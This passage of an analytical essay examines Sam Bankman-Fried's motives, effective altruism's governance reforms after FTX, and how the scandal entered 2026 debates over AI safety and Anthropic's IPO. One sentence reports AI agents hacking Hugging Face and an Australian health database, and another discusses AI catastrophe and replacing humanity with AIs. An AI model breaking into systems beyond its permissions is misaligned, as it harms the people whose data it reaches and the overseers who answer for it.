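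A few days after the bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried exchanged Twitter messages with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Earlier that year he had told her that there must be some line a person shouldn't cross, even for the greater good. She now asked whether he had said that for public relations. He called it one of the dumb things he had said and added that it was "not true, not really". When she asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", he said yes, though not all of it.

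Many people read this as a confession that Bankman-Fried had never believed in effective altruism. Eden Lin argued on Daily Nous that he was admitting something narrower. Piper had just reminded him of his claim that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and Lin took him to be admitting only that this claim had been for show. On Lin's reading, he could have been a sincere utilitarian who hid how far he would go, like the passenger in his old example. Joseph Rachiele disagreed with both readings. He thought Bankman-Fried still accepted limits on what people may do for the greater good, and was taking back only his claim that a harmful business makes it harder to work with others on philanthropy.

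Lin's reading fits the order of the messages best, but it's hard to know how far to trust anything Bankman-Fried wrote that week. White argues in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that Bankman-Fried gave his many interviews after the collapse to stay out of jail. His remarks about ethics did little to help with that, and he said afterwards that he had thought he was messaging a friend. Piper replied that he knew she was a reporter and that she had emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about the exchange. Several commenters on *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* thought he hadn't expected her to publish the exchange. If so, he may have been franker than usual. White reports in *The FTX trial, day eleven* that his lawyers fought to keep the messages from the jury, but the judge admitted them.

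### What Ellison and the judge said

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified on 11 October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximize utility. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, she added that he had considered utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and believed they "didn't work". If she remembered correctly, he knew the sophisticated utilitarian case for following such rules and rejected it.

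She also said that his views made her more willing to lie and steal over time, and that when she joined Alameda she wouldn't have believed what she would later do (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). By 2022 she was preparing a balance sheet that hid money taken from FTX customers and cut Alameda's stated liabilities from $15 billion to about $10 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

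Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had reasons to stress Bankman-Fried's influence on her. But her account of his views matches posts he had written more than a decade earlier, which makes it strong evidence of what he believed. It is weaker evidence that this belief is why he took the money.

At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyer, Marc Mukasey, told the court that he acted without malice and "makes decisions with math in his head". The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that if so, Bankman-Fried would do it again whenever the math seemed to justify it. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan seemed to agree with Roos. Ellison had told the court that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin between destroying the world and making it at least twice as good, and Kaplan called this a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the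 case.

But Kaplan didn't think Bankman-Fried had been calculating for humanity's benefit. "The goal was power and influence," he said, according to The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur*. In his view, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported, Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains. Kaplan also pointed to Bankman-Fried's political ambitions. Fortune (2024) put his political donations at over $93 million and noted that he had once given himself a 5% chance of becoming president. On this view, Bankman-Fried reasoned in expected values but was trying to maximize his own power.

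At sentencing, Kaplan had to assess how dangerous Bankman-Fried was, but he didn't need to settle what Bankman-Fried believed about ethics. His findings about what Bankman-Fried knew are firmer. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried "knew it was wrong" and "knew it was criminal", Courthouse News reported. He also found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath at least three times, according to White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, including when he claimed he hadn't known until the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customer deposits.

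### MacAskill's explanation and Carey's reply

MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried planned the fraud, either as a long con or as a bet for the greater good. He told Harris that a con man would probably not have sought regulation and press attention, and that the fraud made no sense as a calculated bet. He blamed mainly hubris, along with an unusual attitude to risk. He drew on *Why They Do It*, by the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, which found that white-collar criminals are often admired people who act without much thought and don't see what they are doing as fraud.

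He therefore holds that neither effective altruism nor longtermism caused the fraud. The movement had consistently said that ends don't justify means, and someone could excuse extreme behaviour by appealing to global poverty as easily as to the distant future. He thinks that knowing how badly FTX was run, with no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, would have helped most. But he accepts some blame for how he presented the movement's ideas. He had treated the answer to naive utilitarianism as an afterthought, and now plans to make respect for ordinary morality central.

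Naive utilitarianism could have led to the fraud even though the fraud was a terrible bet, because naive utilitarians act on their own estimates, which can be terrible too. Better estimates would not always have led to honesty either. A commenter named Jason suggested that a calculating, amoral person might have chosen a safer fraud, such as secretly putting 40% of customers' deposits into stocks and bonds. Another commenter replied that this underestimates how easily a loss of confidence becomes a run.

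The claim that the people involved didn't see it as fraud fits the evidence poorly. Carey pointed out that the other defendants admitted knowing they were misusing customers' money, and Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried knew it too. MacAskill had also mentioned Bernard Madoff, who ran a giant Ponzi scheme, as an admired man whom nobody took for a bad apple. But a commenter quoted Soltes's own account of Madoff, in which he learned that his son had died and almost immediately wanted to discuss interest rates.

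Carey made the broader case against MacAskill's view in the discussion beneath MacAskill's reflections. He argued that effective altruism had contributed to the fraud in four ways:

- **People:** most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists.
- **Resources:** investors from the movement financed the business.
- **Reputation:** Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving and apparent frugality served as cover.
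- **Ideology:** he held what Carey considered an extreme variant of the movement's own ideas.

The first three points are well supported. For example, TIME reported that two donors from the movement provided Alameda's initial funding, with Luke Ding providing $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lending cryptocurrency worth $110 million. But people, money and a good name would have helped a fraudster with any motive, so only the point about ideology is relevant to why he did it.

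Carey also argued that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population and account for perhaps 0.01% to 0.1% of its startups, yet by his estimate committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever. This argument rests on one very large case, and he chose the comparison after that case was known. He also mentioned smaller crypto crimes in and around the movement, which would be better evidence if someone counted them systematically.

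### Competing explanations

Naive utilitarianism explains the fraud only if Bankman-Fried rejected rules against lying and stealing, knew that he was breaking them, and believed that the good he would do outweighed the harm. The old posts, Ellison's testimony and Kaplan's findings support the first two conditions, but there is little sign of the third. Even Carey thinks it unlikely that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues worked out the harms and benefits in detail. Charity also got little of the money. The Future Fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months, about 2% of the $8 billion missing from FTX. A naive utilitarian could reply that saving Alameda protected much larger future gifts, so the small share isn't conclusive.

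Perhaps Bankman-Fried was simply reckless and greedy, and used ethics as cover. That would explain why he talked about ethics when it was useful, kept poor accounts from the start and lied when caught. It would also explain why he publicly called for crypto regulation, then told Piper that this was "just PR". But the 2012 posts are hard to explain as cover, as are the large donations he made while working at Jane Street. MacAskill remembered him as a shabbily dressed vegan who cooked his own dinner and never seemed to take a holiday, though Bankman-Fried did share a $30 million penthouse with nine other people, and MacAskill admits that he may have been deceived about the rest.

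Sincere beliefs and bad character can also go together, as David Althaus argued in a comment on Greenberg's post. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thought the main danger was overconfidence about facts, such as Bankman-Fried's belief that he could run a company without proper accountants. Wei Dai replied that utilitarianism had probably contributed too, though indirectly, by giving Bankman-Fried huge ambitions, a justification for taking more risk than most people and an easier way to win trust. These views are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than the view that he was purely a utilitarian or purely a fraud. Bankman-Fried already thought theft was wrong mainly because of its penalties, and he was very sure of his own judgment about whether he would face them.

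There might instead be a selection effect, in which maximizing ideas attract people who already like large risks without making anyone more reckless. Hiller thought that utilitarianism appeals to young, foolish and mathematical people, though he noted that other things, such as Led Zeppelin, appeal to them too. A selection effect fits Bankman-Fried, who held consequentialist views before he met MacAskill. If selection alone explained the fraud, his colleagues should also have arrived at Alameda ready to take such risks. But MacAskill had heard only that Nishad Singh was kind, thoughtful and honest, and Ellison said that her standards slipped after she joined. Her testimony is the best evidence that these ideas changed how someone behaved, although she learned them from Bankman-Fried, who was her boss and, at times, her boyfriend.

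## How the scandal changed the movement and entered the politics of AI

While philosophers argued over Bankman-Fried's motives, most effective altruists quickly decided that their principles weren't the problem. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, surveyed 1,312 members about the collapse in December 2022. In its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and 48% had concerns about those organisations' leaders. Only 25% had new concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had none.

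Almost a third of survey respondents (31%) had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures. Satisfaction with the community fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale, based on how people remembered feeling at the start of November. Members who prioritized longtermist causes had fewer concerns than others, even though the Future Fund had paid for much of their work. The figures could overstate or understate the discontent, because the most upset members may have been the most eager to respond or may already have left.

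*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of 398 people a year later. Satisfaction averaged 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse, and 46% wanted the community to change more than it had in response to FTX. But of the 304 who explained their dissatisfaction, only 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the way the movement chooses its causes. The most common change in behaviour, reported by about 31%, was to stop saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas.

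### Reforms at Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was a charity with British and American arms that legally housed around a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. MacAskill and Beckstead were trustees and also held positions at the FTX Foundation. Zachary Robinson took over the American arm in January 2023. His *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) describes how the charity had outgrown its management. Its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, but neither arm had a chief executive, and in mid-2022 the charity had one in-house lawyer. That year some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

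After the collapse, both arms hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and within two years every member of both boards had been replaced. Board members must now disclose any conflict of interest when they vote. Staff check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. In late 2023 the boards decided to break up the charity, partly so that a lawsuit over one project could no longer threaten all the others.

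Robinson doubts the new checks would have exposed FTX. They rely mainly on legal investigations and published reports of misconduct, and he thinks finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit. But the charity is also now more willing to refuse money from donors whose character it doubts, even without evidence of a crime. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had raised such doubts about him in 2018.

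Nearly all of these reforms concern governance. The closest to an ethical reform was making integrity a more explicit criterion for choosing board members, though Robinson deliberately left wider lessons about the movement's culture out of his account. The clearest change on ethics has come from individuals, such as MacAskill with his plan to make respect for ordinary morality central. Starting with governance makes some sense, because reformers can do it without first settling what Bankman-Fried believed. A competent finance department can stop fraud whether the culprit is an ordinary thief or a naive utilitarian.

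Members still disagree about whether anyone has properly examined the leaders' conduct. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000, and the charity has not published the details. Effective Ventures acknowledged in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that knowledge of a crime "isn't the only concern".

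Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's board over its handling of FTX, wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then showed no interest in reform. A Forum post, *We need an independent investigation* (2024), took up her criticism. Robinson replied that the people who know most have legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity couldn't publish enough to restore trust. Robinson's practical objection is fair, but it doesn't answer Kagan's complaint.

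### From a charity scandal to an argument about AI

Early coverage of the scandal, such as TIME's investigation of the movement's leaders, was largely about charity and the people who ran it. AI came up mainly as one of the causes Sam Bankman-Fried had funded.

That changed in September 2026, when prominent people in the industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned loudly about AI, and several called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department responded with a post on X that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked groups that lobby for regulation. Trump called the idea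 of an AI takeover a hoax.

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the hostility to the administration's fear that slowing AI would help China and hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted, and neither the campaign nor this fear depended on FTX.

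Conservative writers brought Bankman-Fried into the politics of AI. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on HotAir, Strom (2026) wrote that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round Bankman-Fried had led. He called the groups that support Amodei's approach to regulation "a clan" and said their independence was a pretence. He also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for crypto regulation with much the same arguments that AI companies now make. A day earlier, Crozier (2026) had made a similar charge about who backs the organisations that warn of AI's dangers, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

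FTX did make the investment, but its bankruptcy estate sold the last of the shares in 2024. The comparison with crypto is more telling, because Bankman-Fried admitted to Piper that his own calls for regulation were PR. His example is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for rules. The rules could still be good, since an exchange with proper audits might not have lost its customers' money.

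Critics on the left used the same scandal to attack effective altruists for being too close to the AI industry. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, wrote that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried, which is too strong, since he was a consequentialist before he joined. Torres, a former defender of effective altruism, also argued that earning to give teaches people to set their integrity aside, because it lets them work for harmful companies if they donate enough. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, wrote that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

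The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, answered the administration in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He credits donors who follow the charity evaluator GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He doesn't mention Bankman-Fried. His figures are good evidence that the movement has achieved something, but they don't show whether its ideas are dangerous when the wrong people act on them.

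### 19 November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The debut valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. The company itself has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, which is more than 450 times what the Future Fund gave away.

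The same day, Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. *'The Altruists' Review* (Berman, 2026) calls it a "bizarre retelling" in which a toxic romance dooms the business. *Netflix's The Altruists wrongly depicts Bankman-Fried's crimes as a love story* (Roberts, 2026) collects harsher complaints from people in the crypto industry. In one scene, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, threatens to ruin FTX unless the couple join an illegal trading scheme, but there is no evidence that this happened. Viewers also objected that the series makes Ellison the mastermind of the false accounts, when the trial evidence pointed to Bankman-Fried. Don Wilson, who runs a trading firm, complained that it should have shown how "the effective altruist ethos" drove their crimes.

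The economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026) argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that technology billionaires took the idea of cost-effective giving from development economists, who had been testing anti-poverty programmes for years, and now use it to excuse reckless ways of making money. She cites Bankman-Fried and Anthropic as examples. Anthropic's share prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

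She is right that a promise to give money away doesn't excuse harm done in earning it, and a sophisticated utilitarian would tell a donor the same. But her two cases differ, because FTX took its customers' money in secret, while Anthropic described the dangers to its investors before they bought shares. Still, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill own no shares and have not agreed to the risk. The founders' pledges don't resolve the harder question of whether it is defensible to build such systems at all.

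### Does concern about AI depend on utilitarianism?

Much of this coverage mixes three charges against AI safety: that it rests on a discredited ethics, that people who misjudged Bankman-Fried shouldn't be trusted about AI, and that the movement's money creates conflicts of interest. A person could accept any one and reject the other two.

Even if FTX did discredit utilitarianism, whether this undermines concern about AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, which is more than die from all causes in a year. That matters under almost any ethical theory. Someone who rejects expected values in favor of rights can object that a few companies are exposing everyone to that risk without their consent.

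If the chance of human extinction is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 8. A government that valued each life at $10 million would pay up to $80 million to remove that risk, but it wouldn't reorganise an industry. The risk becomes overwhelming only if one also counts people not yet born. With, say, 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss is 10 million lives, and a longtermist who accepts that calculation could rank the risk above most of the world's present problems. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the ethics, and anyone who became wary of bold expected-value calculations after the FTX case has reason to be wary of it.

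Effective altruists who worry about AI generally have in mind something closer to the 1% case, or worse. Forlini says they believe AI has a good chance of destroying humanity. To dismiss their concern, a critic would have to show that the probability is far lower than they think, and Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence about that probability. A more careful critic might say that people used to enormous stakes get careless with probabilities and set them too high. That is a reason to ask what people outside the movement think.

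In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer puts the number of effective altruists worldwide in the tens of thousands, so almost none of that 63% can belong to the movement. The poll can't show which moral theory people hold or whether they care about distant generations, though it makes it hard to believe that only utilitarians worry about AI. It also can't show how large the risk is, because one person's "moderate" may be 1% and another's 30%. People may not have reached their view independently either, and Strom thinks that much of the alarm is manufactured.

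Utilitarianism could make some people less worried about human extinction. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. In the same magazine, AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If total well-being is all that matters, and AIs can have far more of it than people can, then replacing humanity might count as an improvement. Anyone who finds that repugnant has another reason to worry about who is building AI.

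### Should people who misjudged Bankman-Fried be trusted on AI?

Professional investors such as Sequoia misjudged Bankman-Fried too. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, thought this only partly excused the movement. According to Longterm Wiki's *If professional investors missed this*, he argued in November 2022 that the movement had far more at stake than investors did and so should have checked more carefully. Investors had other bets, whereas the movement had tied its funding and reputation to one man. Some of its leaders had also heard the warnings from Alameda's early staff.

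The best reply is that people can assess what these leaders say about AI without trusting them. Bankman-Fried's customers couldn't see his accounts, but outside researchers can test many AI systems and publish what they find. Singer adds that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and he cites recent cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. These cases support the general warning but are much weaker evidence that AI will destroy humanity.

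But the charge has more force when applied to choosing whom to trust with AI. The movement has backed particular companies and the people who run them. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Scribner notes, and many effective altruists have since gone to work at AI companies in the hope of making them safer. Those decisions, like the decision to trust Bankman-Fried, depend on judging character with incomplete information. Leaders who set aside warnings about him because his business was doing well could make the same mistake about the head of a successful AI company.

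### Money and conflicts of interest

Williams argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies to restrain them, and wants people he calls humanists to take the lead instead. Anthropic is the obvious example of this closeness. Torres calls it "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market debut to bring the movement billions of dollars. Scribner points out that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, but TIME found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

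A group that hopes for grants from people who hold Anthropic shares has a reason to be lenient toward Anthropic, and a law that halved the share price would also halve the value of the founders' pledges. This can influence even honest people, since people tend to find good reasons for conclusions that suit them.

Defenders can reply that a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false. Many people worried about AI before there was any money in it, and a company seeking investors has reason not to tell them its product might end humanity. The critics also disagree about the money's effect. Strom and Crozier suspect it produces too much alarm and too much regulation, while Williams thinks it produces too little resistance. Both views could be partly right, since a leading company might welcome rules that burden its rivals and oppose a ban that would stop its own work. Observing what these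 groups do when safety and Anthropic's interests conflict, for example over a proposal to halt the training of more powerful models, is a better test than tracing donations.

Disclosure and recusal would help, and Effective Ventures now requires its board members to do both. But they help less when nearly everyone with relevant knowledge has the same conflict, and Robinson found it hard to recruit board members who knew the movement well and had no ties within it. A wider range of donors would help more. KQED reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand in the hope of money from Anthropic's debut. If they hire before the money arrives, they will take the same risk as the projects that spent FTX's promised grants in 2022, because share prices can fall even if everyone at Anthropic is honest.
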